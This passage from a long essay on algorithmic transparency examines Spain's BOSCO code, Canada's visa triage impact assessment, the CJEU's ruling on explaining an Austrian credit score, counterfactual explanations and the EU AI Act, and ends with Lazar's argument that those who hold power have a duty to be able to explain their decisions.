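BOSCO's applicants received neither the process nor the reasons, so the case doesn't show that disclosing the process works better than giving good reasons. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht would also object to a refusal without reasons. A letter giving the reason might well have exposed the error in widows' cases. If it had read, "We refused you because you receive a widow's pension", a widow who knew about the income limit could have replied that her pension wasn't the test.

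This works only if the letter describes what the program did. A ministry that believed BOSCO followed the regulations might have taken its standard explanations from the regulations. It would then have told the widow that her income was too high, and she might have blamed the tax agency's records without noticing the program's mistake.

A truthful letter would probably not have exposed the large-family error. A mother who read that her son hadn't consented would most likely have asked him to sign. She would have objected only if she knew that a ministerial order exempted her from that step. Like the FCA's participants who saw the lender's rule, she could have confirmed that the program followed its rule without noticing that the rule was wrong.

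### Why this code was worth reading

BOSCO's code is unusually useful to outsiders because they can compare it with the regulations. These state who qualifies, and the program is supposed to implement them. A reader can take the provision on large families, find the code that implements it and check whether that code requires consent. Any error she finds there applies to every large family. An outsider would struggle to find such errors by testing the program, since only electricity companies can submit applications and BOSCO looks up the records of real people.

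Publishing the weights of a neural network would not serve the same purpose. If the ministry had trained a network on BOSCO's past decisions, the network might have learned to refuse widows, but no single weight would correspond to the rule on widows' pensions. Civio could use the weights to run the network on invented applicants and compare the results with the regulations. This would be valuable, but Civio would find errors only in the kinds of case it thought to try. A network that predicts whether borrowers will repay could not even be checked this way, because no legal text gives the right answer for each applicant.

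The objection that the public can't use source code is largely right about BOSCO, but it matters little because applicants didn't need to read the code or the functional analysis. They noticed that something was wrong and phoned Civio, whose staff compared the ministry's documents with the regulations and took the problem to officials. De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht would allow experts this kind of access, so the case fits their exception for auditors and researchers better than it fits a policy of full public disclosure. But Civio got access through a right that belongs to any member of the public, not because the ministry had chosen it as an auditor, and the ministry had tried to withhold the code.

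Relying on such experts has weaknesses. Few groups can afford to pursue one program through three courts, and a faulty program may never attract attention if its victims have nobody to call. The confidentiality conditions that the Tribunal Supremo suggested could also undermine its argument that scrutiny by several independent experts makes code safer. If Civio had to keep the code secret, other programmers couldn't check its analysis, and a widow would have to take Civio's word that BOSCO now treated her correctly.

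## Canada's visa triage and its published impact assessment

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses a program to sort visa applications. Federal rules require departments to assess the risks of such programs and publish the results, so nobody had to sue to learn about this one. IRCC released its assessment on 21 January 2022, according to the Open Government Portal. Years later, applicants were still asking strangers online why IRCC had refused them.

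### How the triage works

The program handles temporary resident visas, which cover tourists, visiting relatives and people changing planes. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for Parliament, the department first used it in 2018, on applications from China and India. Three days after publishing the assessment, IRCC (2022) extended it to all applications from outside Canada. An application goes through these steps:

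1. Rules written by experienced officers pick out complex applications, as Bellissimo Law Group explained in a brief to Parliament.
2. A model built from past decisions sorts the rest into three tiers by complexity.
3. If an application is routine, the program can find the applicant eligible, meaning that she meets the requirements for a visit. Some people whom Canada approved for a visit in the past ten years count as routine. An officer judges everyone else's eligibility.
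4. An officer checks for security and criminal problems and makes the final decision. The officer can reopen the question of eligibility even if the program has approved it.

IRCC says this lets it assess routine applicants' eligibility 87% faster. It also sends some of the program's approvals to officers for a full review, to check that the program is working properly.

The program never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal, but it can still affect who gets a visa. Suppose officers would find 4 in every 100 routine applicants ineligible. If the program approves all 100, those four will probably get visas. An equally weak applicant whom the program doesn't classify as routine, perhaps because she has never been to Canada, still has to convince an officer.

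The model is a decision tree, according to a review by the National Research Council, a federal research body. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, report that the reviewers suggested trying more complex models, including neural networks, but IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain. This choice is consistent with Rudin's argument for interpretable models. But IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* says that the department keeps the rules internal to prevent fraud and protect security. The model is therefore interpretable to IRCC's staff but secret from applicants.

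Officers don't see the rules or the program's analysis either. This should keep the sorting from influencing their judgement, though an officer who receives only complex files might guess how the program sorted them. It also means an officer who refuses an application can't tell the applicant why the program didn't treat it as routine.

### What the Directive requires

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers programs that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. Before using one, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the program at one of four levels, from little or no impact (I) to very high and irreversible impact (IV). The level determines what else the department must do.

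IRCC's program is at level II, which means its effects are moderate and probably reversible and short-term. At that level, a department must have at least one qualified expert review the program and must publish the review or a summary. It must also tell applicants in plain language that the decision will involve an automated system. The Directive requires a human to make the final decision only at levels III and IV, so IRCC's use of officers exceeds the requirement.

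The duty to explain also varies. The milder form requires a department to publish a general explanation of common results, while the stricter form requires it to give each person it refuses a meaningful explanation with the decision. Both are in addition to any reasons the law already requires. The Directive also requires departments to release custom source code that the government owns, unless Canada's access-to-information law would let them withhold it.

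The levels are broad. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, also lists a program for spouses and partners already in Canada at level II. Those applicants want permanent residence, so they usually have more to lose than a tourist.

IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* says that a tool does not need the assessment questionnaire if it neither makes nor recommends a decision. IRCC therefore lists its triage of study permits as not requiring an assessment, although sorting can determine how long a student waits.

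### What the assessment discloses

Most of the visa assessment consists of fixed answers such as yes or no. Das and colleagues count 65 questions about risk, only nine of which ask for a written explanation, and 41 about safeguards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* lists the same totals for the current form. An earlier version had 51 risk questions and 34 safeguard questions, so the assessment IRCC completed in 2022 may have been shorter. The table summarises what Das and colleagues found in that assessment.

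| Subject | What the assessment discloses | What it omits or barely covers |
|---|---|---|
| The program's role | It approves eligibility in routine cases, and only officers refuse | How the sorting affects waits and results |
| The model | It uses personal information from several sources and isn't difficult to interpret | Which facts it uses and what makes an application complex |
| Fairness | IRCC has procedures to test for bias, including by gender | How nationality and wealth affect decisions |
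| Safeguards | IRCC logs changes to the program and cases where staff override it | Many of the underlying documents, which aren't public |
| Impact | The effect on rights and freedoms is little or none | The cost of waiting |

Knowing that IRCC has procedures for bias testing doesn't let a reader check whether the tests were any good. The rating in the last row also needs a better defence. IRCC bases it partly on the program automating only approvals. This means the program doesn't refuse anyone, but the people it leaves in the queue could still be worse off.

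The National Research Council's review gives more technical detail, for example on the small share of refusals among the past decisions used to train the model. If officers had refused 10% of applicants, a model that approved everyone would be right 90% of the time but useless for sorting. The developers dealt with this by under-sampling, or training on only some of the more common cases. The reviewers called the overall approach "excellent, simple and clear", but they mainly examined the modelling, not how officers decide. They could recommend other models but not impose consequences, so IRCC wasn't accountable to them in Bovens's sense.

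The review also dates from 2018. The web page for IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) warns that the review predates the Directive and doesn't cover everything the Directive does. The assessment, which dates from January 2022, may also be out of date, because IRCC (2025) said in a briefing for a new minister that it had "adjusted its use of automation on certain visitor applicants" under a strategy begun in summer 2024. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that significant modifications call for a new assessment. IRCC's portal entry was modified in January 2025, but that doesn't show that anyone reassessed the program.

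Newer assessments may be more informative because a June 2025 revision added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

### What applicants asked one another

Das and colleagues compared the assessment and the review with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration, dated June 2021 to September 2025. Software sorted the posts by topic into 42 groups, three of which were specifically about temporary resident visas. The researchers closely read the roughly 160 posts in those three groups, about 5% of the total, and coded them by theme.

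In the first group, people tried to work out why officers had refused them. One poster described a friend who wanted a transit visa for a stopover of about four hours and had reported having C$1,500 for it. The refusal letter said his finances were insufficient for the purpose of the trip. "Is this not enough?" the poster asked. People answered such questions by comparing cases, and advised applicants to prove they owned property or get a letter from their employer approving the leave.

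The second group compared waiting times. One person reported that the official estimate had risen to 400 days, while another had just received a visa after 270. In the third group, people asked whether a US visa would speed things up, and an Afghan living in Kuwait wondered whether to apply alone or with the family.

Das and colleagues identify three mismatches. IRCC and its reviewers can interpret the model, but applicants can't use it to understand their own results. The documents describe one uniform procedure, while applicants believe their treatment depends on their nationality and where they apply. IRCC rates the program's effects as moderate and reversible, while people wait through weddings, job offers and pregnancies. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November and feared that another refusal would count against them later.

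The evidence for the second mismatch is the weakest, because the posts show only that people suspect nationality matters. People who got their visas quickly also had less reason to post, and the data didn't include deleted posts, so the study can't show how common any of these experiences were.

The applicants rarely discussed algorithms. An officer, not the program, had decided that C$1,500 was too little. The case of the man with the four-hour stopover is better evidence of a flaw in the refusal letter than in the impact assessment. If IRCC had published the whole decision tree, he might have learned why his application went to an officer, but not why the officer refused it.

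### Reasons from the officer

IRCC has since changed its letters. IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* says that since 29 July 2025 most refused temporary-resident applicants have received a note from the officer who decided their case. Most refused permanent-residence applicants have received one since May 2026. Das and colleagues collected the posts they studied less than two months after the first change, so the study can't show whether the notes reduced the guessing.

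Early reactions were cautious. In The PIE News' *Canada* (2025), Philipp Reichert of the University of British Columbia welcomed the notes but said it remained to be seen how IRCC would implement them. In December 2025 the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association was still sending IRCC recommendations on "arbitrary" refusals (CILA (2025)). In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, an article about the study, Cassandra Fultz of DF Immigration says she routinely sees refusals that call the purpose of a trip inconsistent with a temporary stay without discussing the applicant's evidence. Such a reason is hardly more useful than the empty ones in the German experiment.

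A note may also be incomplete, because IRCC can remove sensitive parts. IRCC advises people who challenge a refusal in the Federal Court to state that they haven't received the reasons, even if they have a note. The court can then request the complete reasons and check whether anything is missing.

Even a complete note explains only the officer's decision. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that applicants can't formally challenge how the program classified them, and that the records they can obtain have no simple entry showing whether the program played a role. An applicant still waiting after nine months gets no note, because IRCC hasn't yet decided the application.

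IRCC responded to the study by pointing to its assessments, its public AI Register, its written reasons and applicants' chance to ask for reconsideration. An applicant wouldn't learn from any of these why the program hadn't treated her case as routine.

### Registers in Britain and the Netherlands

Other governments also publish lists of their algorithms, and the EU's AI Act adds registration duties. Britain requires central government departments to publish records of certain tools under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. The Netherlands has had a national algorithm register since 2022. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that central government bodies had told it about 433 AI systems, only 5% of which were in the register.

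The absence of an agency from the Dutch register therefore did not mean that it used no AI. The auditors learned how much was missing by asking the agencies directly. A complete register would help auditors choose which systems to examine, but a refused applicant would still need to know whether a listed system had handled their application and what it had done.

### Whether one disclosure can replace the other

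Information about a system helps people who look for patterns across many cases. Because IRCC published the assessment, Das and colleagues could criticise it for saying little about nationality. Legislators need similar information. New Canadian Media recounts that a parliamentary committee investigated in 2022 why approval rates for study permits had fallen as low as 27% among French-speaking Africans, and concluded that racial bias was a factor. No refused student could have discovered this from her own letter, even an honest and detailed one. Nobody has published a comparable independent review of the visa triage.

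An applicant, however, needs to know what was wrong with her application. If she reads in a note that her bank statement covered only one month, she can send more statements. She couldn't learn to do that from the program's published design, test results and source code. Neither kind of disclosure can therefore replace the other, and in Canada neither covers how the program treated her application.

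De Fine Licht and de Fine Licht's policy of giving the public reasons could fill that gap if IRCC also explained the sorting. It could, for example, tell an applicant that her case needed a full review because she had no recent visit to Canada on record. By Cofone and Strandburg's test, disclosing this would hardly help applicants cheat, since IRCC can check its own records and has already told Parliament that earlier approvals matter. IRCC would have a stronger reason to withhold a minimum bank balance, if the program uses one, because an applicant could borrow the money for a month.

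Outsiders would still need statistics to judge whether the sorting was fair. IRCC could publish, for each nationality, how many applications the program sends for full review and how many of those officers approve. Suppose officers approved 95% of the applications sent for review from one country but 60% of those from another. This would suggest the program was making too many people from the first country wait for a review they didn't need, though officers' biases could also explain the difference. IRCC could publish these figures without revealing the decision tree.

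## An Austrian credit score and the European right to an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It did so because of an automated credit assessment by another firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), although her credit score was good. She tried to find out why, and her case led to a ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) in February 2025 on how much a company like D&B has to explain.

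CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*, organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the result. A reviewer who approves every score doesn't count as meaningful involvement, so the law is stricter here than the survey participants who accepted barely supervised algorithms.

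Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. Scholars disagreed about whether this entitled a person to an explanation of their own case or only to a general description of the system. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, thought the entitlement was "a right to explanation, whether one uses the phrase or not".

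Credit bureaus might have avoided having to explain their scores by arguing that they only calculate them and that other companies make the decisions. The CJEU rejected that argument in December 2023, in a case about the German bureau SCHUFA, holding that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. Without that ruling, CK might have had to seek an explanation from the phone company, which probably didn't know how D&B had calculated her score.

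### What the Vienna court wanted D&B to disclose

An Austrian court had already ruled in October 2019 that D&B broke the law by not giving CK meaningful information, or at least by not properly explaining why it couldn't. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss website on data law, D&B had told her that it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic facts about her. If the lender in the loan example told its applicant that it gave equal weight to her income and payment record, she still wouldn't know what was in the record, whether either fact had hurt her application, or by how much.

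The Vienna court that had to enforce the 2019 ruling wasn't sure what D&B had to hand over, so it asked the CJEU. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, from the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF, sets out the court's long list of what D&B might have to disclose. The table applies that list to the loan example and compares it with the CJEU's answer. The last column is partly inferred, because the CJEU left the Vienna court to apply its ruling.

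| What the Vienna court thought CK should get | In the loan example | Under the CJEU's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The data behind each factor | An income of €34,000 and one missed payment | Required |
| The mathematical formula | 2 × income − 30 × missed payments | Not enough by itself, and not always needed |
| The value of each factor in her case | 68 points for income and −30 for the missed payment | A natural way to show how the company used her data |
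| The ranges of data that get the same value | Whether paying two days late counts the same as paying two months late | Probably needed if it affected her result |
| Other people's scores under the same rule, from six months before hers to six months after | Every applicant's score for a year | A court or authority must weigh their privacy against her interest |

### The procedure and principles actually applied

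In its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU explains that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her an algorithm isn't enough, because it isn't concise and intelligible. A detailed description of every step fails for the same reason, as datenrecht.ch notes, and a company can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. The explanation has to help her check that the data are correct, give her side and contest the decision.

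The lender could probably meet this standard by writing: "We used your income of €34,000 and a missed payment from March. The missed payment lowered your score as much as earning €15,000 less would have. You scored 38 and needed 50." It couldn't just write that it considers applicants' finances and payment history. Twelve days after the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), warned the country's financial service providers that a general description would probably not be enough. The explanation must address the individual case, and the authority can fine companies that don't provide such an explanation.

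The word "actually" requires more than a justification. If the applicant's postcode lowered her score, the lender has to tell her so. Under rationale transparency, the lender could instead defend the refusal by saying that people who miss payments default more often, even if its network had relied on something else.

The explanation the ruling requires is also much less than the whole process. An applicant could learn that her postcode lowered her score by 20 points without learning whether people who live there default more often, how often the score is wrong or who chose the weight. She would know how the company had treated her, but the company wouldn't have had to defend its rule. The ruling therefore combines elements of reasons and process, because it requires a short account of the process in one case, written so that the person can use it as she would use reasons.

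### Trade secrets

D&B could object that a proper explanation would reveal its trade secrets. Austrian law generally excluded access to information on that ground, but the CJEU held that EU law doesn't allow a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much she may see. For example, if rivals could copy a lender's table of income ranges, a judge could read the full table and show the applicant only the row that applied to her.

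Such a rule would have helped Loomis, who was sentenced with the help of a formula that neither side's lawyers could describe. But it may be slow to apply. In *A Procedural Sedative*, Metikoš (2025) warns that companies can use the procedure to delay, because the authorities who must do the weighing are already overwhelmed. CK's own case partly supports this. More than five years passed between the first Austrian ruling in her favour and the CJEU's answer, which only told the Vienna court how to proceed.

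### Showing that there was a decision

Austrian authorities have since enforced the duty. In May 2025 a court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that met the new standard, Rijo reports. In a decision published by the privacy group noyb (2025), an Austrian authority found that a company had broken Article 22 by automatically calculating a "RiskIndicator" for someone and passing it on. The company had also not explained the logic to him intelligibly.

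Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has made the right to an explanation harder to use. In April 2021 a man asked a credit bureau for the information it held on him. A mail-order company had looked up his score two years earlier. Such companies can automatically refuse payment by invoice or in instalments if a customer's score is too low. A lower court ruled that this possibility entitled him to an explanation of the score. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set that judgment aside because the lower court hadn't established that anyone had made a particular decision about him based on the score.

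The court's reading is natural, since a decision has to exist before anyone can explain its logic. But it is awkward for a customer who notices only that a shop has asked for payment in advance. Rijo observes that most people discover automated decisions by asking for their data. Someone who suspects his score has hurt him may now have to find out which shop used it, and how, before the credit bureau has to give him an explanation.

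### Computing a counterfactual explanation

The CJEU suggested that D&B could tell CK how different her data would have had to be for a different result. CDBF also recommends such counterfactual explanations, and cites a 2018 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, that sets out a way to compute them. A program searches for an imaginary version of the applicant, x′, who gets the wanted result but differs as little as possible from the real applicant, x. It solves

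min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, y′ is the wanted score and d is the distance between the two versions of the applicant. The first term is large if f(x′) is far from y′, and the second is large if x′ is very different from x. λ determines how much weight is given to reaching the score. The program keeps raising λ and searching again until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

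In the loan example, x is an income of €34,000 with one missed payment, f(x) is 38 and y′ is 50. Suppose the program may change only the income, and d counts every €10,000 as 1. When λ is 0.01, the best answer is an income of €38,750, which scores 47.5. When λ is 1, it is €39,987.50, which scores 49.975. As λ grows, the answer approaches €40,000.

If the program is also allowed to change the payment record, it finds that the applicant would have got the loan with her present income and a clean record, which together score 68. The formula as written would count the 18 points above the pass mark as an error, so a lender with a pass mark should penalise only scores below it.

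How the lender compares euros with missed payments determines whether the higher income or the clean record is the smaller change. If it counts one missed payment as equal to €10,000 of income, earning €6,000 more is the smaller change, but if it counts one as equal to €5,000, the clean record is. Wachter and colleagues proposed dividing each difference by how much that item typically varies, measured as the median distance from the median. This fails for missed payments if most applicants have none, because the median distance is then zero and the program can't divide by it. Someone at the lender has to choose a scale, and that choice determines which explanation the applicant reads.

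An applicant whose record wrongly shows a missed payment needs to know that a clean record would have changed the decision, because she can dispute the entry. If she did miss the payment, she can't undo it, and it is more useful to know what income would have been enough. The lender doesn't know whether the entry is correct, so it should report both. That is easy with two inputs but harder with dozens, when one person may have more than a hundred counterfactual explanations.

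### Advice that puts the burden on the applicant

Both statements imply that the applicant is the one who has to change. Yet she would also have got the loan if the managers hadn't raised the threshold from 35 to 50 in the spring. That counterfactual is equally true, but it concerns the lender's conduct. The CJEU's suggestion covers only changes in the person's data, so a company could follow it without mentioning its own choices. An applicant who reads after every refusal that she should earn more may come to see the refusals as her own failing, while nobody asks the lender to defend its threshold or weights.

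A counterfactual explanation doesn't have to assign blame, though, and it can embarrass the company that gives it. Suppose D&B had told CK that she would have got the contract if she had lived in another district or been ten years older. She couldn't sensibly follow that as advice, but she could take it to a lawyer as possible evidence of discrimination.

Companies have little reason to choose such a statement when others are available. They can also plausibly justify leaving it out, because a program that searches for counterfactuals can exclude facts that people can't change, such as age, to keep its advice practical. Doing so would remove the statements most likely to reveal discrimination. The CJEU connected the right to an explanation with the right to contest a decision, and to help an applicant contest one, a company should report the facts that hurt her, even if she can't change them.

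### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR's right doesn't apply if a person takes a meaningful part in the decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a separate right for some of those cases, in Article 86. Tech Policy Press compares the two in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR*, and the main differences are these:

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
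|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those made solely by automated means | Those based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person decides |
| Who must explain | The company responsible, which may be a credit bureau | The organisation that uses the system to make the decision |
| What it must explain | The logic involved, its significance and the expected consequences | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

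High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness. If a loan officer read a network's recommendation and then refused a loan, Article 86 would entitle the applicant to know what part the recommendation had played. Canadian visa applicants lack this information about IRCC's sorting program. It is less clear whether the loan applicant could also demand the network's reasons, since "the main elements of the decision" might mean only the officer's reasons. Metikoš notes that the CJEU hasn't interpreted the article yet. He hopes the article could come to require interpretable models.

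The article also has gaps. The Act doesn't cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, so a program like BOSCO would probably fall outside it. CK might not benefit either, because D&B ran the scoring system but the phone company refused the contract. She would do better to rely on the GDPR.

Most of the Act's other transparency duties benefit buyers and regulators. Companies that sell high-risk systems must supply instructions that describe each system's accuracy and limits, build in automatic logging, and register the systems in a public EU database. Regulators can demand technical documents, training data and, if they give reasons, source code.

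### Which dates have moved

Companies originally had to meet the Act's high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to amend both the AI Act and the GDPR. The two parts were later separated, and negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI part on 7 May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The AI part took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

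The amendment postponed the duties for listed uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The effect on Article 86 is less clear. The article isn't in the chapter that contains the high-risk duties, but it applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, so a bank could argue that it owes nobody an explanation under the Act until those duties begin.

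The changes to the GDPR are still pending. Article 22 now prohibits solely automated decisions unless an exception applies. The Commission proposed abandoning that structure, which alarmed the digital rights network EDRi (2026). National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were also reluctant to abandon it. According to the Council's note to delegations, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a compromise text from April 2026 kept the prohibition. The compromise would make one exception easier to use by letting a company call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

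The governments settled their position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027. White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the two sides can't start negotiating until then. So in December 2026, people in CK's position still have the right she used. Britain has already loosened its version of the rule. Since February 2026 it has allowed most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards.

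### Whether explanations protect secrecy

Busuioc and colleagues examined a draft of the AI Act and concluded that the EU was replacing transparency with explanation, which would entrench secrecy. They distinguish a logic of disclosure, in which an organisation releases documents and data and outsiders draw their own conclusions, from a logic of communication, in which the organisation keeps the material and tells outsiders about it. When the European Central Bank came under pressure to be more open, for example, it argued that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it, which let the bank control what people learned.

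They think the same thing happens with algorithms. Complicated models are hard to understand, so lawmakers ask for explanations instead of access. The company that made the model chooses how to explain it, although it has an interest in how the explanation turns out. Once people have an explanation, opening the model seems unnecessary, and the company keeps its trade secrets. But nobody outside the company can check the explanation without access to the model. They make the same complaint about transparency in rationale, which they say leaves the keeper of a secret almost unlimited discretion. They cite de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht among the writers they think dismiss disclosure too readily.

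Busuioc and colleagues use the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as their leading example. Tax authorities used an algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and families went bankrupt and had children taken into care as a result. People who challenged the system were told that officials couldn't access its inputs. Busuioc and colleagues accept that most citizens couldn't have made sense of the model, but they want disclosure so that journalists, researchers and regulators can raise the alarm on other people's behalf.

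D&B's treatment of CK before 2025 fits their description well, since it told her that some facts had equal weight and withheld the rest. The CJEU's ruling fits it less well, because in this case at least, demanding an explanation weakened secrecy. CK's right to an explanation gave a court grounds to ask for the trade secrets. A company can no longer answer a customer simply by invoking trade secrecy, and a judge who has seen the material may order the company to release all of it.

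Metikoš is more pessimistic. He reads the ruling as excluding technical information such as the formula, which leaves companies free to write reassuring explanations that don't help people contest decisions. He argues that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation but not to an accurate one. The wording of the ruling supports a more optimistic reading. The CJEU held that a formula isn't a sufficient explanation, but this doesn't prevent a court from ordering a company to disclose the formula as well. And a company that describes a procedure it didn't use hasn't described the one "actually applied", so an inaccurate explanation should count as a breach.

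Even so, somebody has to notice the inaccuracy. A company that claims its files are secret must hand them over. If D&B had sent CK a clear, friendly letter with a convenient counterfactual, it wouldn't have needed to claim secrecy, and no judge would have looked at the model unless she complained. CK had grounds for suspicion because she was refused despite a good score, but an applicant with a mediocre score would probably have believed the letter.

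The best reply to Busuioc and colleagues is that explanation and disclosure can go to different people. CK needs a page she can understand, and a regulator needs access to the model to check whether that page is true. A data protection authority could check a sample of a credit bureau's letters by rerunning the model, without publishing the model or waiting for a complaint. But this reply works only if authorities carry out such checks, and Metikoš doubts they have the capacity.

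The final AI Act addresses some of the criticisms of the draft. Busuioc and colleagues objected that people harmed by a system had no right to information about it and no way to complain to the regulator. Article 86 now gives people a right to an explanation, and Article 85 gives them a right to complain. But the objection to confidentiality still stands. Regulators who obtain source code must protect it as a trade secret, so journalists and researchers can't build on what they find. Civio got a court order for BOSCO's code under Spain's transparency law, and the AI Act would have given it no right to that code.

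Busuioc and colleagues suggest that public authorities could require suppliers of high-risk systems to give up trade secrecy as a condition of purchase. They cite a report by the Netherlands Court of Audit, which found that ministries knew little about the algorithms they had outsourced. The suggestion wouldn't have helped CK, because no public authority was buying anything from D&B, and her phone company had little reason to insist on openness for the sake of €10 a month.

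## Explanation as a duty of those who hold power

European law gave CK a right to make D&B explain her score. Legislators can change the law, which raises the question of whether D&B would have owed her an explanation without that right. Survey experiments can't answer this question, because they measure whether people accept decisions, not whether they ought to. Philosophers who have tried to answer it disagree about who should get the explanation and how much of the process it must cover.

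### An argument from power

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. He thinks software concentrates it. Nobody could once influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions without going through legislatures and courts, but Northpointe's chief executive could do so by telling engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness. The argument runs roughly as follows:

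1. Governments and companies use computer systems to govern people, meaning that they set, apply and enforce the norms by which institutions work.
2. Power over others threatens individual liberty, people's standing as equals and a community's ability to govern itself.
3. Good results can outweigh this objection but not remove it. To remove it, the powerful must also follow proper procedures (procedural legitimacy) and have the right to decide (proper authority).
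4. They meet those two standards only if members of the community can find out whether they do. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement.
5. Members can find out only if the powerful can explain how they reached their decisions and who made them.

Those who govern therefore have a duty to be able to explain their decisions.

Step 4 is the hardest to defend. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies only them and keeps no record. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, the passer-by can't verify that the order comes from a constable. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable any authority.

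Lazar's example doesn't establish a duty to explain decisions, because the town could solve the problem by issuing badges, without explaining how constables decide whom to fine. His other arguments support that duty better. Citizens can't hold officials to rules if they can't tell whether officials follow them. Officials also act in citizens' name, so citizens have a stake in their reasons. Lazar compares a community that relies on opaque systems to someone who makes every decision by horoscope. Even if everything turns out well by luck, she directs her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

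He also claims that people who can't tell whether they have equal standing don't have it. This seems too strong, since an official could treat everyone equally in secret, and people would then lack only the assurance of it. But the argument about holding officials to rules doesn't depend on this claim.

### Why explaining to the individual is not enough

Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations primarily to the whole political community, and only secondarily to the person a decision affects. Suppose a contractor writing software that decides benefit claims adds a residence test that no legislature approved. The software refuses a woman because of that test, but her income is too high for the benefit anyway, so she has lost nothing she was entitled to. Everyone else still has a complaint, because a contractor has changed the law. If the agency explained the refusal only to her, she would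 have little reason to object, and nobody else would hear about the test. She also could not tell from her own file whether the agency had treated similar cases the same way.

When the community asks, officials must be able to provide an explanation that a reasonably competent citizen can follow, or the materials for one. They needn't explain every decision to everybody. Explaining a whole system often fulfils this duty better than explaining single decisions, especially when each decision matters little but together they matter a lot, as when a platform chooses which posts to promote.

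It is less clear that the duty covers a phone company that turns down one customer. Lazar's standards are strictest where the stakes are high and an organisation governs people. He argues that a company's appeal to its customers' agreement to its terms carries little weight when they have no reasonable alternative, or when the data they share lets the company draw conclusions about others who never agreed.

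### What the community must be able to check

The table lists the main things Lazar thinks an explanation must establish. Some of the examples are his, and the others illustrate his points.

| What citizens must be able to establish | What could show it | A problem it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Which rules the system applied | The rules as programmed, compared with the law | Australia's "Robodebt" program claimed debts using an averaging rule that the government had no right to apply |
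| Whether it used proper evidence | The data behind the model and the decision | A lender used people's browsing history |
| Whether it treated like cases alike | Results for pairs of cases that differ only in race | The result changes with race |
| Whether the result was robust | Results after small changes to the data or model | An equally accurate model would have reversed the decision |
| Who was responsible | A record of which people made which choices | Nobody admits to having chosen the rule |
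| Who authorised them | A trail from the decision back to the community | Platforms enforce copyright more strictly than the law requires, because they fear liability |

Most of this concerns the process. Lazar argues that a justification alone isn't enough, because a good argument for a decision doesn't show how anyone reached it or whether they had the right to make it. His view therefore requires more than rationale transparency, but not a technical account of a model's inner workings. BOSCO suggests, however, that for some programs the code is the only reliable record of the rules.

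One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that medicine has clinical trials, and that patients often have good reason to trust doctors, whose interests align with theirs. Those conditions are often missing when institutions use algorithms to exercise power. If a judge detains a defendant because of a risk score, nobody can learn whether he would have been rearrested.

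Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract. Outcomes are good evidence of whether decisions are discriminatory, but even excellent outcomes wouldn't show that the contractor had any right to add a residence test.

### Gaming and necessary secrecy

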